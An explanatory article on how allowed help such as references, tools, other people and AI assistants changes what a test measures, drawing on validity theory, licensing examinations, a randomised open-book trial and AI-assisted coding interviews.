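# Testing AI with and without help: how tools, search, software and other people change what an evaluation measures

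## What help changes about the thing a test measures

Assistance conditions are the rules of a test about what help the test-taker may use, such as reference material, tools, software and other people. Examination boards, employers and researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) all have to set these rules, and their choice can change a score considerably even if the test-taker and the questions stay the same. For example, a physician may have to work out the dose of an uncommon drug for a patient with failing kidneys. In an examination hall she has only a pencil and her memory, but on the ward she can use a drug reference on her phone, dosing software and a pharmacist's advice. Without learning anything in between, she may well get the question wrong in the hall and the same case right on the ward an hour later.

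Whether her score was misleading depends on what the examiners wanted to find out. A test's construct is the ability or quality its makers intend to measure. Her score was accurate if the construct is memory for pharmacology, but if it is safe prescribing, the examination may not have measured most of what makes her safe. Validity is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score. A restricted test (taken with little or no outside help) and a tool-augmented test (in which the test-taker may use tools such as web search, a calculator or code execution) can therefore both have good validity, for different conclusions.

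Tests of AI raise the same problem but use their own terms. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to respond to text with text; chatbots run on such models. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring rule. A model by itself only produces text, so it needs tools to look something up or run a calculation. A tool is an outside program, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, that the model can call while it works. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it the task, manages its memory and tools, and carries out its actions. The budget is the limit on time, text generated, money or attempts. It is harder to separate the test-taker from the help with a model than with the physician, because a company may sell the model and harness as one product and most users never use one without the other.

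### From a score to a conclusion about work

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of what a test's scores mean, not of the test itself. Scores depend on the questions, the people answering and the context of the assessment. The same questions can therefore yield scores with different meanings under different rules, such as open-book (with access to reference material during the test) and closed-book (without it). Whether the open-book version is valid depends on what someone intends to conclude from the scores. Shepard (2016) concludes that validation research should examine particular uses of a test.

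The measurement theorist Michael Kane divided the reasoning from a test to a decision into four inferences, which *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, explains. Scoring turns an observation into a number. Generalisation treats that number as a sign of how the person performs in the test setting overall, not just on the particular questions asked. Extrapolation treats it as a sign of performance in the real world. The last inference, which the guide calls implications, uses the score to make a decision, such as whether to license a physician, hire an applicant or deploy a model.

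Each inference can fail by itself. Even scoring, which looks like the safest, is sometimes unreliable for AI benchmarks. The usual method, as Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe it in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, compares a model's output with a single correct label, often supplied by the benchmark's curators or hired annotators. They sampled 30 items from each of nine benchmarks of common-sense and social reasoning and put them to 117 people. On average, the people agreed with the answer key 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark that asks whether a remark is socially supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Ying and colleagues had picked benchmarks on subjective matters, so the figures carry over poorly to arithmetic or programming. Where the key is this doubtful, a model that scores higher with help may only have become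 better at guessing the key.

Assistance conditions matter most when evaluators extrapolate from a test score to performance outside the test. The physician took the examination without references, but the licensing board wants to use the score to judge how well the physician will work when references are available. The inference might still hold, since physicians who remember more pharmacology might also look things up faster and notice when a reference contradicts itself. Someone would have to check that empirically.

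Messick names two ways a score can fail to reflect its construct. The first is construct underrepresentation, in which the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the ability. A closed-book prescribing exam, for example, does not test finding the right reference entry and judging whether it fits the patient. The second is construct-irrelevant variance, in which people's scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. It can raise or lower a score. Messick's example of irrelevant difficulty is a test of subject knowledge written in such demanding prose that poor readers fail questions whose content they know. Irrelevant easiness arises when the question format gives away clues, or when some test-takers already know the material, as when a musician in a sight-reading test has already practised the piece.

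He thought both threats operate in every assessment, and help tends to trade one for the other. An open-book exam tests the skill of looking things up, which a closed-book exam leaves out, and it doesn't require people to recall facts that no practitioner memorises. But a question also becomes easier if the book happens to contain it along with its answer.

Whether a feature of a test is irrelevant depends partly on the test's purpose. Messick returns to his example of a test written in hard prose. The reading load distorts a test of knowledge, but if the only aim is to predict performance in a job that demands a lot of reading, it is a legitimate part of the measurement and improves the prediction. He calls the matter "tricky and contentious" and extends the warning to realistic simulations of work, the kind of test people are most inclined to trust on sight. Test-takers may be responding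 to clues in the rich context that are unrelated to the ability being measured. Allowing the usual tools makes a test more lifelike, which is a reason to expect better extrapolation but doesn't guarantee it.

### What a person can do with a tool, and what stays behind

Educational psychologists faced this problem when computers entered classrooms. In *Partners in Cognition*, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991) distinguished the effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works in partnership with it, from the effects *of* a technology, which remain after the person stops using it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a pianist who may play more rhythmically while a metronome ticks, but not necessarily after it is turned off.

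The first effect is easy to write down as a subtraction. The assistance gain is

G = S(with help) − S(without help),

where S is the score and both scores come from the same test-taker on the same tasks. The second effect needs one more measurement. Someone has to test the person unaided, let them work with the tool for a while, take the tool away and test them unaided again; the difference between the two unaided scores is the effect *of* the technology, provided that ordinary practice would not have produced the same improvement. A large G is compatible with an effect *of* that is large, zero or negative. A student whose essays improve greatly with a writing program may have learned to write from it, or may have stopped practising.

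"The same test-taker on the same tasks" is also hard to arrange with people, because someone who has just answered a question without help remembers it when the help arrives. Researchers get round this by preparing two matched versions of the test, or by randomly assigning people to one condition and comparing group averages, which shows the average gain but not how much any individual gained. A language model is easier to test in both conditions because a tester can restart it with no record of the first attempt. For the same reason, a model whose internal parameters stay fixed keeps nothing from a session with a tool unless the harness saves notes or the developer trains the model further. Most tool-augmented benchmark results therefore show only effects *with* the tool.

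Salomon and colleagues thought the partnership raised the deeper question of whether intelligence and ability belong to the individual or to the joint system of person and machine. They offered two views, one focused mainly on the partnership's improved performance and the other on what the person retains afterward, which education traditionally values. Perkins (1993) concentrates on effects *with*, and starts from Roy Pea's idea that thinking ordinarily extends beyond the body into other people, written symbols and surrounding objects. On that account, a physician without her references is unusual, and the restricted test measures one part of a system when that part seldom works alone.

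That seems right as a description of work, but the residue still matters. Salomon and colleagues argued that both kinds of effect depend on the person engaging mindfully with the tool. A test of the pair can't easily distinguish an attentive person from one who copies whatever the screen shows. The two perform differently when the tool is wrong or missing.

### Knowing something and showing it

Help can also raise a score by letting test-takers show what they already knew. Cognitive scientists describe this using Noam Chomsky's distinction, introduced in linguistics, between competence and performance. Competence is the knowledge a system has, meaning the internal rules and states that explain an ability, while performance is what the system does when asked to use that knowledge. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". Similarly,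 a speaker who can't follow a sentence with three nested clauses still knows the grammar but has run out of working memory.

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) brought the distinction to the testing of AI, using two cases from research on infants and chimpanzees. Babies drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, which looks like ignorance of gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. Psychologists removed that obstacle by showing infants puppet-show scenes in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air. The infants stared longer at the floating objects, as if surprised, showing that they already knew unsupported objects should fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, and one explanation is that they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky,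 in a human family and taught him American Sign Language, which needs no vocal tract. Even without that obstacle, he learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax.

In both cases, the procedure is to find a constraint that might be hiding the ability, remove it, and see whether the failure goes away. For example, an image classifier may have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can describe the picture in any words. For a fair comparison, Firestone advises putting human-like limits on machines, putting machine-like limits on people, or fitting the task to each separately. Ying and colleagues cite later work in the same direction, including Hu and Frank's (2024) finding that incidental demands of a task can mask a language model's abilities.

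The two possible outcomes aren't equally strong evidence. If the failure persists after someone removes one constraint, another constraint may still be causing it, which is presumably why Firestone says only that "we might feel safer" in concluding that chimpanzees lack the competence. If the failure disappears, the help may have supplied the answer. The puppet show avoids this problem because nothing in it tells an infant that floating is odd. But a drug reference that lists the right dose for patients with failing kidneys does supply the answer if the question was whether the physician knew the dose. Firestone also notes that theorists still dispute the exact status of the distinction. In testing, it is mostly useful for asking whether a piece of help removes a limit on expression or adds knowledge.

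### When help is fair

School testing has the longest record of dealing with how help changes what a test measures, because schools give some students accommodations such as large print, Braille, extra time or a person who reads the questions aloud. A student who grew up speaking Spanish may do worse on a mathematics test in English than on the same test in Spanish, for reasons that have nothing to do with mathematics. *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance* (Sireci, Li and Scarpati, 2003) uses this example and describes the aim of accommodations as removing barriers irrelevant to the construct, the skill or knowledge the test is meant to measure, while keeping the construct intact. Help is fair when it removes such a barrier and the test-taker still has to supply that skill or knowledge. This rationale is still the standard one. *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*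 (Lovett, 2025) teaches accommodations as a way to reduce construct-irrelevant variance, meaning differences in scores that come from something other than the construct.

Whether a form of help is fair depends on what the test is meant to measure. Reading the questions aloud is a reasonable accommodation on a mathematics test, which isn't meant to measure how well people decode print. On a reading test, it probably makes the test one of listening comprehension instead. For that reason, a summary of Sireci's later advice, published by NAGB, the board that oversees the United States' national school assessment, recommends keeping scores from reading tests presented orally separate from standard scores. Extra time on the same reading test may be fine, assuming the test isn't meant to measure speed.

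Researchers proposed the interaction hypothesis as a way to check fairness from test scores. It says that a proper accommodation raises the scores of students who need it and doesn't change anyone else's. If G(N) is the average assistance gain of the students who need the help and G(O) is that of the others, the hypothesis requires G(N) > 0 and G(O) = 0. If everyone gains, the help may simply make the test easier, in which case giving it to only some students is unfair to the rest.

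Sireci and colleagues reviewed about 40 empirical studies for the National Academies' *Keeping Score for All* (2004) and found the hypothesis in that form "on shaky ground". In most of the relevant studies, all groups gained. One study gave students mathematics and science tasks with and without packages of accommodations. Students with disabilities improved by a large effect size, 0.94, but those without disabilities also improved, by 0.44 or 0.55 depending on which accommodations they received. The reviewers therefore proposed a weaker condition, G(N) > G(O), under which others may gain so long as the intended group gains more. They suggested that a gain for everyone could mean that the standard conditions are too strict for all students. For example, if a test is not supposed to measure speed and everyone does better with another half hour, the time limit was an obstacle for everyone.

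The evidence is mixed even for the weaker condition. The review classed six of its 14 experiments on students with disabilities as supporting the hypothesis, two as partly supporting it and six as not supporting it. This is partly because the same label covers very different students and kinds of help. Comparing gains also can't by itself show whether the help supplied what the test was meant to measure, since a crib sheet would also help weak students more than strong ones.

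Two other checks from the same literature get closer to that. The first is whether the scores are plausible. In a study of Kentucky's state tests described in the review, Koretz and Hamilton (2000) found that accommodated students with intellectual disabilities scored above their classmates without disabilities. This result is hard to believe as a measure of what the students knew, and suggests that some helpers were doing part of the work. The second check is whether the scores predict later performance. Braun, Ragosta and Kaplan (1986) fitted a formula predicting college grades from scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, using students who had taken it under standard conditions. They then applied the formula to 1,000 students with disabilities who had received accommodations. For students with visual or physical disabilities, accommodated scores predicted grades about as well as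 standard scores did. For students with learning disabilities, the formula predicted better grades than they went on to earn, though the gap was smaller when high-school grades were included. This second check tests Kane's extrapolation inference, and it is the most informative of these checks because it compares the aided score with something outside the test.

The same logic applies to AI models, with one gap. Students who receive accommodations usually have a diagnosis or other evidence of need that doesn't come from the test itself, but models have no equivalent diagnosis. Giving a model a written description of a picture removes an irrelevant obstacle if the test is meant to measure reasoning, but does the tested work for the model if the test is meant to measure vision. An evaluator can't tell which has happened from the score alone. Evaluators can narrow this down by comparing tasks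 instead of comparing students, as schools do. Help that removes a particular obstacle should raise scores on tasks that contain it and have little effect on the others.

### Two rankings from one test

An invented example shows why the choice of conditions matters. Two test-takers, A and B, who could be people or models, take the same test twice, once without help and once with it.

| Test-taker (invented figures) | Without help | With help | Assistance gain G |
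|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 30 |

A leads B by 20 points without help but trails by 6 with it, because help raises B's score by 26 points more than A's. In any pair, the one that starts behind overtakes the other when its extra gain from help is larger than the original lead.

Both rankings are valid. An employer who cares about the quality of the finished work, and whose staff always have help, should prefer B. A teacher who wants to know which of the two has mastered the subject should choose A, as should anyone hiring for a job where the network goes down. It would be a mistake to use the scores with help to judge how well someone works without it, or the reverse.

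The gain alone doesn't show how well a test-taker did with or without help. A third test-taker who went from 10 to 50 would have the largest gain, 40 points, and would still come last under both sets of rules. The maximum score also limits gains. Out of 100, A could gain at most 20 points and B at most 40, so we would expect some difference in their gains. This limit doesn't explain the whole difference, because A gained a fifth of the points available to it and B gained three quarters. But on an easy test, a strong test-taker can seem to get nothing out of help only because there were no points left to gain.

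B's 90 is a score for B with that particular help and budget. With a worse reference book, or half the time to consult it, B might score 70, which would put A ahead again.

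## Professional examinations with and without reference material

Most licensing examinations now give candidates some of the material that practitioners use and exclude the rest. By choosing what to provide, examiners decide what a new lawyer, physician, accountant or engineer has to know from memory.

### What candidates may use

In July 2026, ten jurisdictions, including Maryland, Missouri and Oregon, gave the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination for the first time. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a not-for-profit organisation, writes the exam for people who want to practise law in the United States. NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) reports that 2,640 people completed it and that 50 jurisdictions plan to start using it by July 2028.

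Candidates take the nine-hour test on their own laptops in a supervised room. The exam runs in a special browser that prevents them from opening anything else during the test (NCBE, *Preparing for the NextGen UBE*). It includes a notepad, a spell checker and, for some questions, legal materials. The table is based on NCBE's *Official Examinees’ Guide to the NextGen UBE* (2025).

| Kind of question | Share of the score | Legal materials |
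|---|---|---|
| 120 separate multiple-choice questions | 49% | Candidates answer from memory |
| Six sets of questions, each about one set of facts | 21% | Sometimes, such as extracts from statutes or judgments |
| Three performance tasks of about an hour each | 30% | Always: a case file and a small library of sources |

Supplied materials therefore affect at least 30% of the score and at most 51%. How much candidates must remember also depends on the topic. NCBE's *NextGen UBE Content Scope* (2025) stars the topics that candidates must know from memory. NCBE may test the unstarred topics with or without legal materials, and when it provides none, candidates must remember enough to recognise that the topic matters to the facts. This makes sense because a lawyer at work can look up the rules on partnerships, but only after noticing that two friends who share a business may have formed one.

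Examiners can change which law candidates must remember even when legal practice stays the same. Until February 2028, questions on family law will come with the relevant law attached. From July 2028, according to NCBE's *About the NextGen UBE*, family law will be a core subject and will be tested like the others. A question about child custody could then measure how well a candidate remembers the law instead of how well she reads a statute.

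The examination also tests legal research in a limited form. Candidates may have to suggest search terms, judge how much authority a source carries, or decide whether a given collection of sources is sufficient, but they can't run the search. When NCBE was still planning the examination, the legal news site *Above the Law* objected to this kind of design. Its article *'New And Improved Bar Exam' Promises To Be Neither New Nor Improved* (2021) argued that the real skill is finding the cases and working out that they matter, which a packet of selected sources makes unnecessary. The research tasks partly answer that objection by asking candidates to judge sources and plan a search, but candidates never have to rethink a search that has returned 400 irrelevant cases. They also have no legal database, no documents that their firm drafted for earlier clients, no AI assistant and no senior lawyer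 to ask.

The Daily Record's *New bar exam sees rocky rollout in MD and beyond* (2026) quotes one candidate, Joe Catron, who took the older bar examination in July 2025 and the new one a year later. He found the two similar but called the new one "more practical", mainly because of the writing. NCBE says its trials showed that the new exam measures applied skills better than the older one, but nobody can yet compare the first candidates' scores with their later work as lawyers.

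In medicine, the rules depend on the stage of a career. Students and new doctors who take the United States Medical Licensing Examination get a table of normal laboratory values, but no textbook, drug reference or search engine. The American Board of Internal Medicine, which certifies specialists in adult medicine, offers physicians who want to keep their certificates an online test, the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, with 600 questions spread over five years. They may consult printed and electronic resources as they would in daily practice, but may not get help from other people. Many physicians keep the questions on one screen and their references on another, and on average they answer most questions in less than two minutes, according to MDedge, a medical news site.

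ABIM's rules on AI are mainly meant to keep its questions secret. Physicians may not copy, adapt or transmit a question, even in part. McDonald (2026), in *Protecting the Validity of Assessment*, lists violations that include importing a question's full text into an AI tool, taking screenshots and sharing questions in online forums. ABIM has temporarily suspended a small number of the nearly 90,000 participants for such violations. It has removed even fewer from the assessment, and they must now take a supervised examination instead. The American Board of Radiology has a similar concern about its online test. Podgorsak (2024), in *AI/ChatGPT Will Not Be Used To Generate OLA or Exam Content*, wanted to make sure that AI tools don't release its questions to the public.

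None of these ABIM rules bans AI tools as such. A physician who asks a chatbot how kidney failure affects the dose of a drug seems to be consulting an electronic resource, which the rules allow. If she pastes in the whole case, she breaks the rules, even if the chatbot gives her the same fact. Describing the case in her own words may also break them, since that could count as adapting the question.

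Examiners in accountancy and engineering also choose which references candidates can use. In the US examination for certified public accountants, some tasks come with extracts from accounting standards or tax law and a client's documents, and candidates have an on-screen calculator and spreadsheet. Until the end of 2023, they also had a searchable database of the standards, and some tasks asked them to find the right passage, which the examiners now select for them. Candidates for a US engineering licence get a searchable electronic handbook of formulas and tables, and in some specialties design standards as well, but they can bring only an approved model of calculator. At work, the accountant would also have last year's files and a reviewer, and the engineer would have design software and a senior colleague to check the drawings. None of these examinations allows help from colleagues, including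 ABIM's, which permits almost any written material.

### Why examiners keep help out

A licence is granted to one person, so examiners want to know that the answers are that person's own. ABIM's *To Share or Not to Share* (2025) describes the board's assessments as tests of an individual physician's knowledge against a common standard. If a colleague supplies an answer, the score reflects what the two of them know together, but the physician will later treat patients without that colleague. A reference book is less of a problem, because the candidate still has to find the right page and apply it to the case. AI tools are hard to classify because they give written information, like a book, but can also take the facts of a case and return an answer, like a colleague. Employers who test job applicants have the same difficulty.

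Examiners also want everyone to work under the same conditions. If candidates chose their own references, some would have better ones, and some would be better at using them. Davies, McLean and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of factual recall and higher-order cognitive domains*, a study of a London medical school, cite research in which people with less educated parents or from poorer backgrounds tended to be less skilled at using the internet. Giving every candidate the same engineering handbook removes the difference in references and probably reduces the effect of the difference in skill. But supervised exams depend on the venue, and in Washington State, 647 candidates couldn't take the new bar examination in July 2026 because of an infrastructure problem there.

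A third concern is keeping the questions secret. ABIM says that hundreds of physicians write and review its questions, and that it may have to discard any that leak. Until someone notices a leak, later candidates can get the question right because they have seen it before, which is the irrelevant easiness that Messick described. Full internet access makes leaks more likely because candidates can send questions out during the test as easily as they can look information up.

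Some knowledge also has to be available immediately. A physician can't search for the protocol before treating a cardiac arrest, and a lawyer in court has to object before the witness answers. People need other knowledge to recognize when to look something up. NCBE requires candidates to know certain rules of professional conduct from memory, including those on conflicts of interest and on talking to someone who has their own lawyer. A lawyer who has forgotten that the second rule exists won't think to look it up during such a conversation.

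This last argument supports testing some knowledge from memory, but not all of it. Much legal work allows time for research and even demands it. Flanagan (2025) notes that a lawyer who answered a client without adequate research could face a charge of malpractice. The article also describes anecdotal reports that law schools switched from open-book to closed-book examinations to imitate the bar examination as their graduates' pass rates fell. The rates kept falling, and Flanagan thinks the change didn't prepare students better for practice either.

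### A randomised trial with an electronic reference

The worry behind many closed-book rules is that a reference will let weak candidates look up what strong candidates know, so that the test no longer tells them apart. ABIM tested this on physicians. Lipner, Brossman and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics*, report a randomised trial with 825 physicians who held an ABIM certificate. Everyone took the same 120 questions, a modified version of the examination for renewing a certificate. The researchers randomly put each physician in one of four groups:

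- closed-book with the usual time;
- closed-book with 15 extra minutes;
- open-book with the usual time;
- open-book with 15 extra minutes.

Physicians in the open-book groups could use UpToDate, a subscription reference that summarises the medical evidence on diagnosis and treatment. Random assignment matters because physicians who choose to use a reference might differ from the rest in age, confidence or knowledge.

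Physicians spent an average of 110.3 seconds on each question with the reference and 79.2 seconds without it, a difference of about an hour over 120 questions. They opened the reference, UpToDate, on 45% of the questions, according to I.M. Matters' *‘Open-book’ format does not appear to affect MOC test performance* (2017). If all the extra time went into those questions, each look-up took a little over a minute on average.

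ABIM (2017) concluded that an open-book format would probably have a minimal effect on the pass rate. The reference may still have raised some scores. All the participants had earned an ABIM certificate at some time, so many of them probably scored well above the pass mark, and a few more correct answers would not have changed whether they passed.

The most interesting result is about how well the questions separated strong candidates from weak ones, which test designers call discrimination. Lipner and colleagues calculated it with item response theory, a family of models that relate a person's ability to their chance of answering a question correctly. A common version is

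P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the person's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is its discrimination. With a larger a, the chance of a correct answer rises more steeply as ability increases. Average discrimination was 0.34 in the closed-book groups and 0.39 in the open-book groups, and the difference was statistically significant. So the reference did not let weak physicians catch up, and if anything the questions separated physicians slightly better when they could look things up.

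The improvement is small. With the two figures used as *a* in the formula, a person one standard deviation above a question's difficulty is more likely to answer correctly than a person one standard deviation below it, by about 17 percentage points closed-book and 19 open-book. The improvement may occur because a physician with good judgement sometimes misses a closed-book question after forgetting one detail. With a reference, she can look that detail up, but a physician who wouldn't know what to search for can't. The trial didn't test this explanation.

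Lipner and colleagues also checked whether access to UpToDate changed what the examination measured. They found that one strong dimension accounted for the scores with or without it, and concluded that the examination measured the same thing in both conditions. This is good evidence that the open-book version hadn't become mainly a test of searching, but it can't rule out a smaller change. If physicians who know more medicine are also better at searching UpToDate, this kind of analysis may not separate the two abilities.

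The trial has other limitations. The physicians were volunteers and the result didn't count towards their certification, so they had little reason to study and may have tried less hard than in a real examination. The researchers tested only one reference, UpToDate. The examination was shorter than the real one, and giving physicians more than 15 extra minutes might have changed the result. Three of the four authors worked for ABIM, which was already planning to add outside resources to its examinations, and the company behind UpToDate was a possible supplier. None of this makes the result wrong, but it would be more convincing if an independent group had found it in an examination that counted.

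The physicians liked the format. Of the 760 who answered a survey afterwards, 87% said it reflected the way they practise, though only 54% said they'd had enough time to look things up. In an editorial published with the trial, Steven Weinberger, a former head of the American College of Physicians, objected that ABIM was focusing too much on whether questions separate high scorers from low ones. He thought it was more important to find the gaps in a physician's knowledge that matter to their practice and help to close them. This is a fair criticism of what the trial can show, because a question can separate physicians well and still be about something none of them will ever need, and the trial didn't compare scores with patient care.

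ABIM went ahead with the change. Lipner (2018) reports in *Physician Driven Change* that more than 4,000 physicians used UpToDate in real recertification tests that spring, and that ABIM planned to allow it in all such tests in the autumn.

### Which questions the internet makes easier

Davies and colleagues studied much more open conditions. Second-year medical students at Imperial College London had to pass an end-of-year examination to continue. In 2019, 320 students took it closed-book. In 2020, because of the COVID-19 pandemic, 337 students took it at home, unsupervised, with access to the whole internet. Each examination had 128 multiple-choice questions, with about a minute for each.

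The researchers expected the internet to help most with simple facts, so two of them sorted the questions by whether students had to remember something or to understand or apply it.

| Type of question | Closed-book, 2019 | Open-book, 2020 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remembering a fact | 73.0% correct | 88.7% correct | 15.7 points |
| Understanding or applying | 70.4% correct | 84.4% correct | 14.0 points |

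Scores on both types of question were much higher in the open-book year. The gain was 1.7 percentage points larger for factual questions, a real but modest difference. The difference looks larger in odds, meaning the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds were about 2.9 times as high in the open-book year for factual questions and about 2.3 times as high for the others. Odds are arguably the better measure here, because scores on factual questions were already close to 90% and had less room to improve.

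The large gain on questions about understanding is a little surprising. Davies and colleagues suggest that some of the answers were online. They also suggest that students in a closed-book examination may miss such a question because they have forgotten a fact it depends on, even though they could do the reasoning. In that case the internet let them show competence they already had, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the gain this explains.

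The results also don't show how much of the overall rise of about 14 points came from using the internet. The two groups were different students answering different questions, apart from 16 questions that appeared in both years. The researchers argue that the years were comparable because the school selected and taught the students in the same way, and the examiners set the same pass mark each time before anyone knew that the second examination would be open-book. But the 2020 students were also at home and could have helped one another. The researchers found no evidence of this and gave each student the questions in a different order, but they couldn't rule it out. As they point out, cheating would probably have helped with both types of question, so the comparison between types is more reliable than the overall rise.

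Scores also bunched together, with the middle half of students spanning 14.9 points in 2019 and only 6.2 in 2020. Many students got nearly everything right, which makes it harder to distinguish a good student from a very good one. This seems to conflict with the ABIM trial, where questions distinguished slightly better between test-takers when they had the reference. I suspect the results differ because the help and the questions were different.

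The physicians used UpToDate, a single reference for practising doctors, to answer questions about patients, while the students could use the whole internet and mostly faced questions about basic science. When the same medical school moved its final-year examination online, with more weight on clinical reasoning, the median mark was the same as the year before.

Davies and colleagues therefore advise examiners to consider how easily a student could search for each answer. A student has to work out what information she needs, find it, and make sense of it. Examiners can make the first two steps part of the test. A student can type the name of a disease into a search engine, but if the question describes only the patient's symptoms, she has to work out the disease before she can look it up. A question can also give the patient's haemoglobin level and leave the student to realise that the patient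 is anaemic.

### Preparing for a different test

Older studies often found the opposite of the Imperial College result. *Comparing open-book and closed-book examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 37 studies published up to June 2013, 30 of them on performance. On the whole, people did better in closed-book examinations, particularly when they had prepared more for them. This may be because students study less when they know in advance that they will have the book.

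The difference between the two scores then has two parts:

observed difference = help from the book − marks lost through studying less.

Suppose that having the book adds 10 points to a student's score, but she studies less because she expects to have it and loses 12 points as a result. She will score 2 points lower in the open-book examination than in a closed-book one. An experimenter who wants to measure only the effect of having the book has to keep people from adjusting their preparation, for instance by telling them the rules on the day. A school deciding which examination to adopt needs to count the change in preparation too, because its students will adjust. A language model with fixed parameters can't study harder for a closed-book test, so this problem is smaller when researchers test the same model under both conditions, although a developer can train a model with one set of rules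 in mind.

Durning and colleagues found unclear evidence on preparation, but suggested that students may prepare more for closed-book examinations. They also found that open-book examinations seem to take longer, which fits the ABIM trial, and that the two formats differed little in how much people learned from taking the test. *Does the Format of an Assessment (Closed Book or Open Book)* (2023), a later review, found mixed effects on learning overall, but people forgot less after closed-book assessments. This is a reason for schools to keep some closed-book tests even if graduates will always have references at work.

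### Testing memory and searching separately

Durning and colleagues saw no good case for using only one format, and suggested that licensing bodies might combine them. The new bar examination does this in a way, but it reports a single number between 500 and 750. As a simplified example, suppose one candidate gets 80% on the multiple-choice questions and 60% on everything else, while another gets 60% and 80%. With the official weights, their totals are

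0.49 × 80 + 0.51 × 60 = 69.8 and 0.49 × 60 + 0.51 × 80 = 70.2.

The two candidates look almost identical, although one is much better at remembering the law and the other at working with documents. This may be acceptable to a licensing board that only has to decide whether each one passes, but a law firm choosing between them would want the two results separately.

Erlich (2017), in *Because Life Is Open Book*, describes a final examination at Tufts University School of Medicine in Boston that tested students separately with and without reference material after six weeks in family medicine. One part was a closed-book test of knowledge. In the other, students had limited time and access to the open internet. They read about a patient, recommended what to do, cited a source for their recommendation and rated the strength of the evidence for it. This part tested more than a multiple-choice question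 answered with a search engine would, because students had to show where their answer came from and how far to trust it.

Over three years, 599 students took both parts, averaging 82% on the closed part and 81% on the open one. The internet may still have helped them, since the two parts asked different questions and the open questions may have been harder.

Erlich also compared the scores with the grades that supervising doctors gave the students for their work with patients. Among students with poor clinical grades, two-thirds scored below average on the open part, compared with half on the closed part. Roughly half of any group will usually score below average by chance, so the closed part seems to have done little to identify students who struggled in the clinic. The open part did somewhat better. Most studies of open-book examinations lack this kind of check against performance outside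 the test. However, the result comes from one school, and Erlich acknowledges that the examination needs more detailed validation.

In response to AI, the University of Sydney makes a similar division across whole degrees. Under its "two-lane" approach, some assessments are secure, such as supervised examinations and in-person interviews. Staff control the conditions and can decide whether to allow AI. Others are open, such as essays and projects done at home, and students may use AI for them because staff cannot reliably enforce a ban. The secure assessments then have to provide the evidence that a graduate can do what the degree certifies.

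At Tufts, the open part was an examination meant to measure how well each student could find and use information. At Sydney, a good mark for an open project is weak evidence of what a student can do, with or without AI, because her own contribution may have been large or small. To measure how well she works with AI, staff would have to allow AI in a secure assessment or question her in person about a project she used it for.

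## Job interviews with and without AI assistants

Employers can change their tests much faster than licensing boards can, and since 2025 several technology companies have rewritten their interviews for programmers. Meta and Google let some applicants use an AI assistant, while Amazon has banned this, although all three companies want to know how well an applicant will program at work.

### The traditional interview and the working day

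*Designing Conversational AI to Support Think-Aloud Practice in Technical Interview Preparation* (2025) describes a traditional coding interview, in which a candidate writes a program to solve a set problem while explaining her thinking aloud. The problem is short and needs no background, such as finding the shortest way through a maze. An interviewer watches, and the candidate has no outside help.

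Job interviews rarely match how programmers work. Tristan Hume, in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), notes that programmers seldom face deadlines of less than an hour, and that nobody watches them or expects a commentary. Hume leads work on making programs run faster at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models. In his field, people also have to understand existing systems and sometimes build their own tools for finding faults, which is hard to test in 50 minutes. AI has also taken over much of the typing. By April 2026, it generated 75% of new code at Google, which engineers then approved, according to Exponent's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026).

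The observer can also affect the score. *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers* (Romaniuk, 2026) cites experiments in which being watched raised programmers' stress and lowered their performance. This is irrelevant difficulty in Messick's sense, unless the job involves programming while others watch.

The topics of the interview questions seem less of a problem. Romaniuk compared 945 public practice questions with ordinary software projects and found that most of the knowledge they test has a plausible use there. He thinks relevant questions can still make a bad interview if there are too many for the vacancy, or if candidates have to answer under artificial constraints. For example, a programmer may well need to find a shortest path at work, but she would have documentation and probably an afternoon to do it.

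### Meta's interview with an assistant

In October 2025, Meta began piloting a 60-minute interview in which candidates have an AI assistant. It replaces one of two coding rounds in the final stage of hiring. The fullest public account is *Meta's AI-Enabled Coding Interview* by Evan King, a former Meta engineer whose firm helps people prepare for interviews. He relies mostly on what candidates told him, so some details may differ from Meta's own rules.

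The candidate works on a project of several files that other people wrote. Her screen shows the files, an editor and a chat window, where she can choose among models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The assistant can read the project but can't change it, so she has to type or paste in any code herself. After five or six minutes of introduction, she works through one extended problem:

1. She finds and fixes a bug, usually a small one such as a number stored in the wrong format. Some interviewers forbid AI for this part, and others leave it to her.
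2. She builds the main feature, which takes roughly 120 lines of code or more. Here the interviewer expects her to use the assistant.
3. She makes the program cope with larger inputs that are too much for her earlier solution. This may mean replacing the whole method, and some candidates received offers without finishing it.

In Meta's AI-assisted coding interview, interviewers grade the same four qualities as in the traditional round: problem solving, code quality, verification and communication. Verification includes running the code and checking what the assistant wrote. One candidate received negative feedback for seeming to rely heavily on AI. But Wahome reports in *Using AI in Meta’s AI-assisted coding interview (with real prompts and examples)* that, according to Meta's official guidance, using the assistant is optional and won't affect the result. He doubts this, because a candidate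 who uses it well gets more done in the hour.

Candidates still do the other coding round without AI. Meta therefore assesses each candidate with and without help, much as Tufts assessed its medical students. Because the two rounds use different problems, the difference between a candidate's results doesn't measure her assistance gain.

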